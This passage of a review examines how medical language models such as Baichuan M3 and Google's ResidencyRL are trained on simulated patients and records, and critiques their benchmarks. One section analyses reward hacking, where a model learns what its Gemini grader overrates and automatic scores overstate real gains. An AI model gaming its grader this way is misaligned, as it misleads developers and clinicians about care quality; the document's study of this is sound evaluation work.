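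The test closely resembles M3's training. In both, the model questions a simulated patient, chooses tests and makes a diagnosis, while a language model checks its questions against a list of clinical points. M3 practised this repeatedly with feedback, but Baichuan reports no such practice by the physicians. Baichuan excluded some content that is easy to add to any consultation, such as restating the patient's age. However, it describes no deduction for unnecessary questions at the first station, whereas the scoring at the other two penalises unnecessary tests and wrong diagnoses.

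M3's scores also rose with the length of the conversation. On questions that explore other possible causes, it kept improving while some general models levelled off. M3 may follow up answers better, or it may work through a longer list. A fairer comparison would give the doctors and the model the same number of questions, or tell the doctors to be as thorough as possible.

The safety result is harder to dismiss, because a doctor who doesn't ask a patient with a headache about sudden onset or a stiff neck may miss a brain haemorrhage, and a model that always asks would be useful. But the physicians' score of 40.1 measures which safety questions they asked, and many of those questions would have made no difference to that particular patient. The score therefore doesn't mean that the physicians would have missed 60% of emergencies.

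Diagnosis is therefore the more important comparison. M3 also ranked first in diagnosis, but the large margin over physicians that Baichuan headlines is for questioning. Li, Shung and Stadie's experiment showed that collecting more findings does not necessarily improve the diagnosis. It would be good to know whether M3's extra questions led it to diagnoses that the physicians missed.

Outside researchers could answer some of this if they had the ScanBench test. *Baichuan-M3-235B*, Baichuan AI's download page for the model, says ScanBench "will be open-sourced soon". It also says M3 is for research and reference only.

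### HealthBench and outside tests

M3 scored 65.1 on HealthBench and 44.4 on its Hard subset, against 63.3 and 42.0 for GPT-5.2-High. M2 had scored 34.7 on Hard, so M3 gained 9.7 points, or 28%, which the download page wrongly gives as 28 percentage points. *Baichuan-M2* lists a Hard score of 46.2 for the original GPT-5, so M3 was not clearly the best model on that subset. The biggest improvements over M2 included noticing missing context and asking for it, which suggests that the consultation training carried over to other health questions.

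HealthBench is a rubric test, and Baichuan trained M3 on rubrics, so other kinds of test are more informative. *Medmarks* compared M3 with the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the general model M3 is based on. M3 scored higher on open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516), where the scoring most resembled its training, and slightly lower on tasks with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603).

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models follow clinical guidelines, a skill Baichuan had not trained for directly. They used GPT-5.2 to turn guidelines into decision trees and wrote a case for each path. The model receives the guideline and either reads the whole case at once or has to question a patient. A second score measures how far its steps depart from the guideline's path, so lower is better.

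| | M3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, whole case given | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Correct decisions, patient must be questioned | 35.1% | 26.6% |
| Departure from the path, whole case given | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Departure from the path, patient must be questioned | 68.3 | 63.7 |

When M3 had to question the patient, it made more correct decisions than Qwen3-235B and came second among the 16 models tested, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 (45.4%). This supports Baichuan's claim that its training improved questioning. But when M3 had all the information, it did worse than the model it started from. Chen and colleagues suggest that medical training may have damaged its underlying reasoning. The test covers only the narrow task of following a supplied guideline, and language models generated the cases and scored departures from the guideline's path. Still, the best model was wrong in more than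 half of the cases that required questions, so ranking highly is not a reason to trust any of them with a patient unsupervised.

There is less outside evidence on safety. M2 scored 90.6% on the safety section of *MLB* (2026), a benchmark that 300 licensed physicians helped build, and its developers attribute that score to targeted training.

Medical experts rated a Baichuan model's answers directly in only one comparison, which was also for M2. The company took 57 complex cases with no agreed correct answer from meetings of specialists at leading Chinese hospitals, and asked the experts to compare M2 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They preferred M2's communication in 67% of evaluations, but its diagnosis in only 43% and its safety in 34%. M2 was still preferred more often than gpt-oss-120B on all three, so many of the remaining evaluations must have been ties. M2's lead was largest for clarity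 and smallest for safety.

M3 led on HealthBench Hard for less than a year before other developers passed its score. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes medical training that brought Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about a ninth of M3's parameters, to 50.1, though the judges and settings may differ.

### Baichuan-M4

Baichuan released its next model in June 2026. *Baichuan-M4* (2026) describes a system for continuing care, with a memory of the patient's history and tools for searching the medical literature and reading images. Its training uses SPAR++, which rewards key moments in a consultation, such as recognising a risk in time. The model can earn a bonus for using fewer turns, but only if the consultation's medical quality passes a threshold. Without that condition, the bonus could encourage premature closure, as the penalty for asking questions seems to have done in Murphy and Saenz's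 experiment.

M4 beat GPT-5.5 by 15.9 points on HealthBench Hard. Its error rate was 3.3%, barely lower than M3's 3.5%. It scored 86.9 on a test of remembering details from long medical conversations, compared with 65.8 for M3. It also led on the original ScanBench and on a new version with follow-up visits, but this time Baichuan reported comparing it with other models, not physicians. The company says doctors should not use M4's output directly for final diagnoses, treatment plans, prescriptions or emergency decisions.

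## ResidencyRL: training on simulated patients

Baichuan splits a consultation into stages and rewards each one separately. ResidencyRL, a training method Google published in August 2026, gives one reward for the whole consultation, from the first question to the treatment plan and written notes. The method is named after residency, the years of supervised practice that American doctors complete after medical school. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model only with the same model before training. This comparison can show whether practice on simulated patients improves a model that already knows a great deal of medicine, but not whether the trained model diagnoses better than physicians.

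### Gemini in every role

Google's Gemini models supply the patient, the correct diagnosis and the grade for each training encounter. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the case, including the correct diagnosis and a ranked differential, and grades the encounter. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient. The model in training plays the doctor and also starts out as Gemini 3.5 Flash, so at first the doctor and the patient are the same model with different instructions.

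To create a case, a program draws the patient's age, ethnicity, location and personality from population statistics and picks one of 81 complaints, such as back pain or a rash. Gemini 3.1 Pro then fills in the symptoms, medical history, medication and diagnosis, using findings from DDXPlus, an existing dataset that links diseases to their symptoms. A language model checks each case for contradictions and medical errors, then accepts, corrects or discards it, but this check also relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgement. The correct answer in Murphy and Saenz's simulator followed from rules the researchers had written, but here a language model supplies it, so the model's medical errors can be treated as correct answers.

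Most of the cases (49,870) are ordinary online consultations. In another 5,000, the diagnosis depends on a fact that the patient reveals only when asked the right question. The remaining 2,583 are adversarial. A patient may play down the symptoms of a heart attack, resist going to hospital, or hide an addiction while asking for opioids. The patient gives in after one direct question at the mildest of three levels and keeps up the deception for several turns at the hardest. For M3, by contrast, Baichuan made its simulated patients more passive.

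*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) lists invented facts, inconsistent characters and unrealistic behaviour among the known faults of patients played by language models. To limit these, ResidencyRL's simulator checks each draft reply for eleven kinds of mistake, such as being too cooperative or showing knowledge the patient wouldn't have. The simulator has no access to the doctor model's private reasoning or notes, which might otherwise lead it to confirm a suspected diagnosis.

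### From swollen lips to a diagnosis

One training case is Wendi, a 33-year-old office administrator whose lips began to swell late the night before. She thinks it is an allergic reaction. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause angioedema, swelling that is dangerous if it reaches the airway. If the doctor asks what medication she takes, the simulator is instructed to say only "a blood pressure pill". It names the drug only if the doctor asks for the exact drug or its class.

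The model first asked about trouble breathing and swelling of the tongue, which would mean her airway was at risk. She said her lips felt tight but not itchy and that she had no hives, which makes an ordinary allergy less likely. The model then asked whether she took any prescription drugs, particularly for blood pressure. When she mentioned the pill, it asked for the exact name and how long she had been taking it. With that answer, it diagnosed angioedema caused by lisinopril and rated the case an emergency. It recommended stopping the drug, having an emergency department monitor her airway, and switching her to a different type of blood pressure drug.

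The transcript also has some weak points. The simulator is instructed to answer only the first question when a message contains several. The model asked about allergies and any family history of unexplained swelling in the same message, and Wendi mentioned only her penicillin allergy. The model never asked about her family again, although it later listed hereditary angioedema as a possible cause. Its last message told her that a provider would be with her shortly, while the emergency referral went into the notes. That is risky unless a clinician reads the notes immediately.

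### The reward

Gemini 3.1 Pro grades 26 aspects of the encounter, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 5, in eight separate calls that also cover safety errors. It has the case's correct diagnosis in front of it. The grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, go into this formula:

*R* = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

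| Error | Penalty | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a harmful or contraindicated treatment | 3 | All |
| Missing a red flag | 3 | Adversarial |
| Under-triage | 3 | Adversarial |
| Inventing clinical information | 2 | All |
| Revealing the clinician's plan during the conversation | 2 | All |
| Not asking a required screening question | 2 | Adversarial |
| Any other safety problem | 1 | All |

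There are smaller penalties for technical errors and for long conversations, and the total penalty can't exceed 3.

These penalties can outweigh everything the model does well. An encounter with top grades throughout earns a reward of 3, but that drops to 0 if the model missed a red flag in an adversarial case. A mediocre encounter, graded 3 on every aspect with no safety errors, earns 1.5. On HealthBench and in Baichuan's reward, good marks elsewhere can make up for a dangerous mistake much more easily.

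However, because the penalties are capped, once the model has missed a red flag, inventing the patient's medical history adds no further penalty, apart from any effect on the grades. The separate penalty for missing red flags applies only in adversarial cases, which make up 2% of the training mixture. In the other 98%, a missed red flag reduces the reward only by lowering the ordinary grades.

ResidencyRL trains the model with GRPO. It rewards thorough history-taking and has no length penalty before the 30th turn. The penalty then rises from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40. Without it, the model tended to work through exhaustive lists of symptoms. Over the first 100 training steps, the median encounter grew from about 18 to 23 turns. In Murphy and Saenz's experiment, GRPO with a single reward for the whole conversation led the model to ask fewer questions, but that experiment penalized every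 question.

Longer conversations alone don't explain the trained model's higher grades. Liévin and colleagues put five of the best training encounters into the untrained model's prompt as examples. This raised its history-taking score from 0.40 to 0.52, but the trained model scored 0.62 with shorter conversations (19.9 turns against 22.3).

### Results on the training rubric

The first test used 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial cases from the same generator, graded with the same rubric as in training. In the ordinary cases, the share of diagnoses with a grade of at least 4 out of 5 rose from 86.4% to 88.4%. The adversarial cases showed larger changes:

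| Adversarial cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis graded 4 or 5 | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended a contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Under-triage | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The drops in missed questions and missed red flags are large compared with the statistical uncertainty. For diagnosis and contraindicated actions, the confidence intervals before and after training overlap. After training, the model still missed a red flag in nearly a third of these deliberately difficult cases.

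Under-triage did not improve. The trained model missed a red flag in 63 cases but rated only nine cases as less urgent than they were. In at least 54 cases, it missed a red flag but still chose a high enough urgency level, perhaps because it tends to err toward urgency. Finding more red flags may help the next doctor, but there is no evidence here that it got more patients to urgent care.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) says that a higher score on the training rubric is uninformative by itself. Liévin and colleagues likewise treat such scores mainly as a check that training worked, and rely on other tests for their main evidence.

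### New cases, same grader

Clinicians have since tried AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, with real patients. One of AMIE's tests follows 120 simulated patients through three visits each, so the model has to use information from earlier visits and adjust the treatment. ResidencyRL had trained only on single visits.

| Category | Before training | After training | Difference |
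|---|---|---|---|
| Management reasoning | 80.1% | 88.4% | +8.3 |
| Patient communication | 83.7% | 92.2% | +8.5 |
| Clinical skills | 79.6% | 84.8% | +5.3 |
| Precision and memory of earlier visits | 90.0% | 92.7% | +2.6 |
| Following guidelines | 84.2% | 86.7% | +2.5 |
| Diagnosis and management | 90.4% | 90.7% | +0.3 |

*ResidencyRL* says that the trained model outperformed the original in all six categories, but only the first five gains are statistically significant. The biggest gains were in communication and in reasoning about ongoing care, so the training appears to carry over to follow-up visits.

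However, the grader was again Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Google, actors played the patients in the original AMIE study, and specialist physicians compared the system with 21 primary care doctors. ResidencyRL's version replaced both the actors and the specialists with language models and included no doctors for comparison.

For a test on cancer patients, oncologists wrote 300 cases and the treatment plans that served as the answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the trained model higher in 42.9% of cases and the untrained model higher in 18.6%, with no significant difference in safety and triage. Because oncologists wrote the answers, the gains don't depend entirely on diagnoses that Gemini generated, though they still depend on Gemini's grading. Oncologists who reviewed 100 of the cases found that the trained model took more focused histories but often asked several questions at once, as it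 had with Wendi.

### AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD

Two tests from outside the project score the final diagnosis against a known answer, which makes it harder to do well merely by writing what the grader likes. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned exam questions and other cases into conversations with a simulated patient, and found that a model's accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its score on the original exam questions. In the version that *Medmarks* describes, the model has up to 20 turns to question the patient and order tests, and another language model decides whether its diagnosis names the same disease as the answer key. AgentClinic isn't completely separate from ResidencyRL, since Samuel Schmidgall is a lead author of both.

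CRAFT-MD tests the model on the same cases in different forms. The model either reads the full written case or questions a simulated patient, and it answers in its own words or by choosing from a list. Another version gives it a summary.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, conversation, own words | 58.1% | 62.8% |
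| CRAFT-MD, written case, own words | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| CRAFT-MD, conversation, multiple choice | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, summary, multiple choice | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| CRAFT-MD, written case, multiple choice | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Liévin and colleagues report that none of these differences reached statistical significance. On the AgentClinic hospital cases, the trained model got 13 more of 200 patients right. If training had made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The figure for the exam cases is 18%. Six of the seven scores rose, which is encouraging, but the CRAFT-MD scores come from the same cases, so they aren't independent evidence.

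Liévin and colleagues also note that the gains were largest where the model had to gather information and put the diagnosis in its own words, which they take as a sign that it learned to question patients better. But when it answered in its own words, accuracy also rose by 3.2 points on the written cases, where there was no patient to question. The gain in conversation was 4.7 points, so better questioning may account for only about 1.5 of them.

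Training barely reduced a larger problem, the drop in the model's score when it had to question the patient instead of reading the full case. The drop was 23.2 points before training and 21.7 after. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports a similar drop with the CRAFT-MD approach applied to neurosurgery board questions.

### What the clinicians preferred

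The best evidence in *ResidencyRL* comes from practising physicians. The trained and untrained versions of the model both handled 299 new cases designed by clinicians, inside a system that Google's experts had already tuned for the untrained version. Board-certified physicians then compared pairs of encounters without knowing which model was which. Liévin and colleagues excluded three of the 100 pairs because of simulator problems, leaving 97.

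| | Preferred trained model | Tie | Preferred untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Safety of the plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |

The physicians preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of cases, its management plan in 75.3% and its diagnosis in 66.0%. Most pairs tied on invented facts, with no significant difference. These results are strong evidence that training produced consultations doctors consider better. They don't show how often the model would help or harm a patient, and the comparison didn't include consultations by physicians.

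Much of the preference was probably for thoroughness. The automatic grade for diagnosis across the 299 cases was already 4.98 out of 5 before training, which left almost no room for improvement. Raters could also see which model asked more questions, even with the models' names hidden.

One pair shows why thoroughness can matter. A 64-year-old man had twice lost the ability to speak normally that morning, probably because of a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The untrained model asked about his symptoms once, ended the conversation, and wrote in its notes that he had high blood pressure and diabetes, though it had never asked about either. Both happened to be true, but a doctor reading the notes would not have known they were guesses. The trained model asked about his conditions, medication and family history over about ten turns before sending him to the emergency department.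 The reviewing physician preferred the history it took but wondered whether a patient in such an emergency should go to hospital first.

A language model still played the patients in this comparison. The clinicians judged 99 of 100 encounters realistic, which suggests that the transcripts contained few obvious faults, but real patients could answer the questions differently.

### The automatic scorer's bias

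An appendix to *ResidencyRL* compares the automatic scorer's results with the clinicians' preferences. For each of the 97 cases, Liévin and colleagues subtracted the untrained model's score from the trained model's on a five-point rubric written for that case, averaging over three simulations. The trained model's mean lead was 0.63 points overall. Its median lead was 0.61 in the 85 cases where clinicians preferred it, and still 0.31 in the 12 where they preferred the untrained model or saw no difference.

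The scorer therefore separates some of the better encounters from the worse ones, but it rates the trained model higher even where clinicians don't. Liévin and colleagues think this is probably because training optimised the model for similar automatic grades.

Some of the difference may not be bias. The clinicians compared one pair of encounters per case, while the scorer's figures average three simulations, and the trained model may have done better in the other simulations. Twelve cases are also too few for a precise estimate. As a rough guide, though, the trained model's average lead on this rubric across all 299 cases was 0.50, and subtracting 0.31 would leave only about 0.2.

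### Does transfer rule out reward hacking?

Liévin and colleagues argue that consistent gains across different tests are evidence against pure reward hacking. That argument is weaker than the number of tests suggests, because Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the training encounters, AMIE's multi-visit test and the cancer cases. A model that had merely learned what Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highly could improve on all three. AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD are harder to exploit in this way, but the gains there were uncertain. The clinicians' preference is what makes pure reward hacking implausible, though some of the gain in the automatic scores may still come from exploiting the scorer, as the appendix suggests.

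Language models used as judges can also give higher scores to models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this tendency in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama and Mistral judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same preference in rubric-based scoring. A general preference for Gemini models can't explain ResidencyRL's gains, because the trained and untrained models are both Gemini and should benefit about equally. The greater risk is that training moves the model towards whatever Gemini 3.1 Pro overrates.

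Judge models from other companies can test for this, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A panel described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses GPT, Gemini and Claude models, and counts a criterion as met only if all three mark it as met.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google, ran such a test in October 2026. It used ResidencyRL to train a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to conduct first interviews with psychiatric patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain from training was 0.270 when graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.165, about 39% less, when graded by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The model improved under both graders, but much of the measured gain depended on which company's model did the grading.

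The study also replaced the simulated patients with psychiatrists playing 60 patients, each of whom spoke with both the trained and the untrained model. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts and scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. This is better evidence of transfer than anything in *ResidencyRL*, because people both played the patients and judged the results. But this study, too, compared the trained model with the untrained one and not with doctors.

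Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the trained model in 55 of the same 60 pairs. It agreed with the psychiatrists on which transcript was better in 68.3% of pairs, slightly less than the 72.2% expected by chance, given how often each favoured the trained model. Gemini therefore identified the better model overall, but was no better than chance at identifying the patients for whom the trained model had done worse, which are the cases developers most need to find.

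Testing on simulated patients also overstated the gain. With Gemini grading in both settings, training raised the score by 0.34 when a model played the patient and by 0.21 when a psychiatrist did. The trained model's interviews lasted a median of 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with psychiatrists. The two settings used different software, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the model had learned to interview patients who revealed information far sooner than the psychiatrists did.

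### Errors that every Gemini model shares

Other judges and human actors can expose a biased scorer, but a factual error in the training cases is harder to find. In Wendi's case, the model's plan also advised against ARBs, another group of blood pressure drugs, because they might cause the same swelling. If Gemini overestimated this risk, Gemini 3.1 Pro might write a case in which avoiding ARBs is the correct answer. The simulated patient would say nothing to contradict it, and the grader would reward the advice. A model that recommended an ARB would lose points even if that was the right choice. Because the model in training comes from the same family, it may well start with the same error, and RL would strengthen it.

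DDXPlus provides some protection because it ties diseases to findings from outside Gemini, but it doesn't establish which treatment is best. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "shared blind spots" and say that avoiding them requires outside clinical evidence. Schmidgall and colleagues had three psychiatrists review each of 128 candidate test cases, and 127 were approved after revisions. No clinician individually reviewed the diagnoses and treatments in their 48,243 psychiatric training cases. Doctors could check a random sample of such cases to estimate how often the reward counts a wrong answer as correct.

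## Doctors' past decisions as rewards: colon cancer treatment

ResidencyRL uses a language model to define the correct treatment. Hospital records can be used instead, since they show what doctors chose for real patients and often why. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used doctors' decisions from such records to train a model to choose first-line treatment (the first drugs a patient receives) for colon cancer. Each record gives one defensible choice, but it may not be the only one or the best.

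### A hidden patient record

The dataset covers 950 adults with colon cancer: 665 for training, 143 for choosing between versions of the model, and 142 for the final test. GPT-5.2 read the oncologists' notes and extracted each treatment plan and the reasons for it. It also turned the notes into a structured record of the patient's condition, leaving out the plan. The team excluded patients who were in clinical trials or had no definite plan. They also excluded patients with no recorded course of chemotherapy, so the training data included no patients whose doctors had decided against chemotherapy.

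The model starts with a one-line summary of the patient and has five turns to look up facts and recommend a treatment. It can make several requests per turn, but only for facts that a record could contain, such as the patient's creatinine level, which reflects kidney function. It can't ask for judgments, such as whether the patient is fit for a particular drug. A small search model returns the entry that best matches each request. If the record doesn't contain the fact, the search still returns the nearest entry, so a request for a missing genetic test could return a different test's result.

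### Three scores in one reward

GPT-5.2 then judges the whole attempt against the oncologist's plan and reasons, which the model never sees. It gives scores from 0 to 5 for gathering the right information without needless questions, for the choice of treatment, and for the reasoning that connects the two. The reward is

*R* = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − penalties

The penalty is 0.2 if the model makes an invalid request and 0.4 if it runs out of turns without recommending a treatment.

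The judge's instructions only partly allow for more than one good answer. They treat FOLFOX and CAPOX, two common chemotherapy combinations, as clinically equivalent, but only an exact match with the oncologist's plan can score 5 for treatment. A model that picks CAPOX where the oncologist picked FOLFOX therefore gets 4 at most. The judge also ignores doses because the notes don't record them consistently, though the dose can matter a great deal for a frail patient.

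Adding the scores together hides which parts of the task the model did well. An attempt that scores 5 for information, 1 for treatment and 4 for reasoning has the same total as one that scores 1, 5 and 4. GRPO uses only the total, so it reinforces both attempts equally, although the model investigated well but chose the wrong drugs in the first and did the reverse in the second.

Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) compares the attempts on each score separately and then adds up the results. *GDPO* (2026), which introduced the method, reports that the method kept more combinations of rewards distinct than GRPO did. The table illustrates the method with four invented attempts at one case, none of which incurs a penalty.

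| Attempt | Information | Treatment | Reasoning | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | +1.00 | +0.32 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | +1.00 | +0.84 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Attempt A's information score is 1.73 standard deviations above the group's average and its treatment score is 1.41 below, so these deviations add up to +0.32. GDPO then rescales these sums across the training batch, a step not shown in the table.

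GDPO gives the better treatment choice a higher advantage here only because of how the other two attempts, C and D, scored. If C and D had each scored 3, 1 and 4, the advantages of A and B would swap. If the group contained only attempts like A and B, the two scores would cancel out and GDPO, too, would give them equal advantages. A developer who cares most about the treatment would still have to give that score more weight, but Chen and colleagues weighted all the components equally.

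### Results against GPT-5.2 and four oncologists

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and ran every model three times on each of the 142 test cases.

| | Reward | Information | Treatment | Reasoning | Gave a recommendation | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.339 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% | 9.0 |
| Llama with GRPO | 0.571 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% | 4.3 |
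| Llama with GDPO | 0.609 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.512 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% | 38.4 |

With GDPO, the average reward was 79.60% higher than the untrained model's and 18.82% higher than GPT-5.2's. Most of the lead over GPT-5.2 comes from the five-turn limit, which the small trained model had practised under and GPT-5.2 had not. GPT-5.2 ran out of turns in 17% of its attempts, and the 0.4 penalty for this accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. The judge was also instructed to score such attempts 0 for treatment. If it did so, GPT-5.2 averaged about 3.25 for treatment when it made a recommendation, compared with 3.49 for the trained model.

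The evidence that GDPO is better than GRPO is weaker. GDPO also did much better with a Qwen model, but it did slightly worse with a GLM model, and the team trained each combination only once.

Four oncologists then worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules, six to ten each. They averaged 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the model trained with GDPO and 0.544 for GPT-5.2. The GDPO model's lead over the oncologists equals 0.4 points out of 15, and Chen and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive.

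The oncologists averaged 2.9 out of 5 for treatment, which on the judge's scale is just below the score for a correct main regimen with a minor flaw. They may have made some poor choices because they were not used to learning about a patient through a search tool. But often they probably just disagreed with the doctor who had treated the patient.

### The ceiling set by imitation

A reward for agreeing with past doctors can't show that a model is better than they were. Suppose oncologists chose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. A model that copied all their decisions would get full marks, while a model that chose the best treatment for every patient would lose marks on the other 20.

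This ceiling limits the model's score more than its ability. Doctors' occasional slips differ from case to case, so a model trained on hundreds of decisions may learn the usual choice and avoid the slips, but its answers in those cases would still be scored as wrong. A mistake that most of the doctors share is worse, because the model will learn it and be scored as correct.

The same goes for local habits. Three oncologists wrote the plans for 103 of the 142 test patients. If they prefer FOLFOX where another hospital would use CAPOX, a model can raise its score by learning that preference. This may explain part of the model's 3.4 for treatment in the comparison with the four oncologists.

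*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether closer agreement with doctors' records makes a better treatment plan. Using more than 8,000 patient records from a Chinese hospital, the researchers fine-tuned a model to imitate the doctors' decisions, then trained it further with GRPO. GRPO raised agreement with the doctors' choice of treatment strategy from 73.8% to 76.5%. Physicians then compared plans for 100 cases without knowing their source. They chose the imitation-only model's plan as the best in 51.2% of comparisons, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the original doctors' in 22.7%.

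The GRPO model's extra agreement with doctors' past decisions did not make its plans more appealing to physicians, who rated its reasoning and the feasibility of its plans slightly lower. Physicians also rated both models above the doctors they had learned from, which a score for agreement with those doctors could not have shown. However, the physicians were judging written plans, and a model's full explanation may look better than a busy doctor's notes even when the treatment is no better.

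### Guidelines as the standard: GatorOnco

Chen and colleagues based the reward on doctors' actual decisions rather than on guidelines because they regard guidelines as a starting point, from which doctors often depart for reasons specific to the patient. They want the model to learn those departures. This makes sense when the departure was justified, as it was for the woman whose doctor stopped diltiazem instead of giving her more furosemide. But the model receives the same reward for copying a departure that came from habit or outdated knowledge. The judge is given the doctor's documented reasons, but it uses them as the answer key without assessing whether they are sound.

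GatorOnco, from the University of Florida, relies more on guidelines. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, cite research showing that about a quarter of colorectal cancer patients receive initial treatment that departs from guidelines. Their model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, can search the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres, while it works on a plan. Its reward still depends on how the plan compares with an oncologist's answer, but oncologists first reviewed the old plans and updated those that didn't meet NCCN standards. This should remove many outdated treatments that Chen and colleagues' method leaves in the reference answers.

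GatorOnco's reward is 0 if the model picks the wrong type of treatment, such as surgery instead of chemotherapy. Otherwise it is

*R* = 1 + 0.5 × (2 × number of shared drugs) / (drugs in the model's plan + drugs in the oncologist's plan)

A program can calculate most of this reward without a judge's opinion, but the reward handles equivalent treatments badly. FOLFOX consists of fluorouracil, leucovorin and oxaliplatin, and CAPOX of capecitabine and oxaliplatin. If the oncologist chose FOLFOX, a model that recommends CAPOX matches one drug and scores 1 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 1.2. A model that recommends FOLFOX but omits the oxaliplatin matches two drugs and scores 1.4, so an incomplete version of the oncologist's plan scores higher than a complete alternative.

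Lyu and colleagues kept 79 of their 395 cases for testing. Five oncologists rated plans by GatorOnco, untrained Llama and the hospital's own oncologists on a five-point scale, without knowing which source each plan came from.

| | GatorOnco | Oncologists | Untrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.22 | 4.22 | 2.72 |
| Correctness | 4.09 | 4.11 | not given |
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.77 |
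| Readability | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.22 |

These ratings are better evidence than agreement with an answer key, because a rater can approve of a plan that differs from the original. They still reflect the opinions of oncologists at one hospital. Two of the five raters had helped annotate the cases, so they may have recognised some of the plans. GatorOnco had also trained on 166 billion tokens of the hospital's clinical notes, so comparing it with untrained Llama doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

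### DiagAgent and SALUS: records turned into simulators

Records also lack results for tests the doctor never ordered, so a model that orders one of them gets no result. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, addressed this by training a second model, DiagGym, to generate the missing results. DiagGym learned from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. It takes the patient's history, earlier test results and final diagnosis, and generates a plausible result for the next test.

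DiagAgent, the model in training, doesn't see the diagnosis. It orders tests from DiagGym until it is ready to name the disease, and it is rewarded for a correct diagnosis, relevant tests and fewer turns. On simulated cases from three sources outside its training data, it diagnosed 63.8% correctly, compared with 60.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Its lead was larger on physicians' scoring criteria, at 50.3 to 39.1.

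DiagGym generates results using the recorded diagnosis, so it can also hide mistakes in the record. If the hospital diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who really had a clot in the lung, DiagGym will tend to generate results that fit pneumonia, and the reward will then favor the wrong diagnosis.

*Salus*, a 2026 system for difficult diagnoses, divides the work into three roles. One lists possible diseases, another decides whether to continue testing, and the third proposes tests. GRPO training discourages the system from settling on a diagnosis too early. *Salus-7B*, the model's download page on Hugging Face, reports that it got 83.6% of complex cases right on the developers' own benchmark, compared with 80.3% for GPT-5.2, but cautions that this is not evidence of clinical safety.

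Such a simulator would be much harder to build for treatment. A blood test shows the patient's condition without changing it, so a model can learn typical results from other patients with the same disease. To simulate a treatment, the model would have to predict how a patient would have fared on drugs that the doctor decided against.

### Patient outcomes as rewards

A model rewarded for survival or recovery could learn to choose better treatments than the doctors in its training data did, but it would face the same problem of unobserved outcomes that limited the AI Clinician. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models to predict outcomes instead of choosing treatments. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) does this for hospital readmission within 30 days, and *OncoReason* (2025) does it for cancer survival.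 Such predictions can be checked against the patient's record, but a model that predicts death accurately may not be able to choose treatments that prevent it.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained HCC-STAR, a liver cancer model, with rewards for ranking treatments in line with guidelines and for estimating survival accurately. They report a "hypothetical" median survival of 51 months for patients treated as the model advises, compared with 29 and 32 months under two standard staging systems. This gap could reflect which patients received the recommended treatment rather than the benefit of the advice. Patients who are well enough for surgery live longer partly because they were healthier to begin with, a problem known as confounding.

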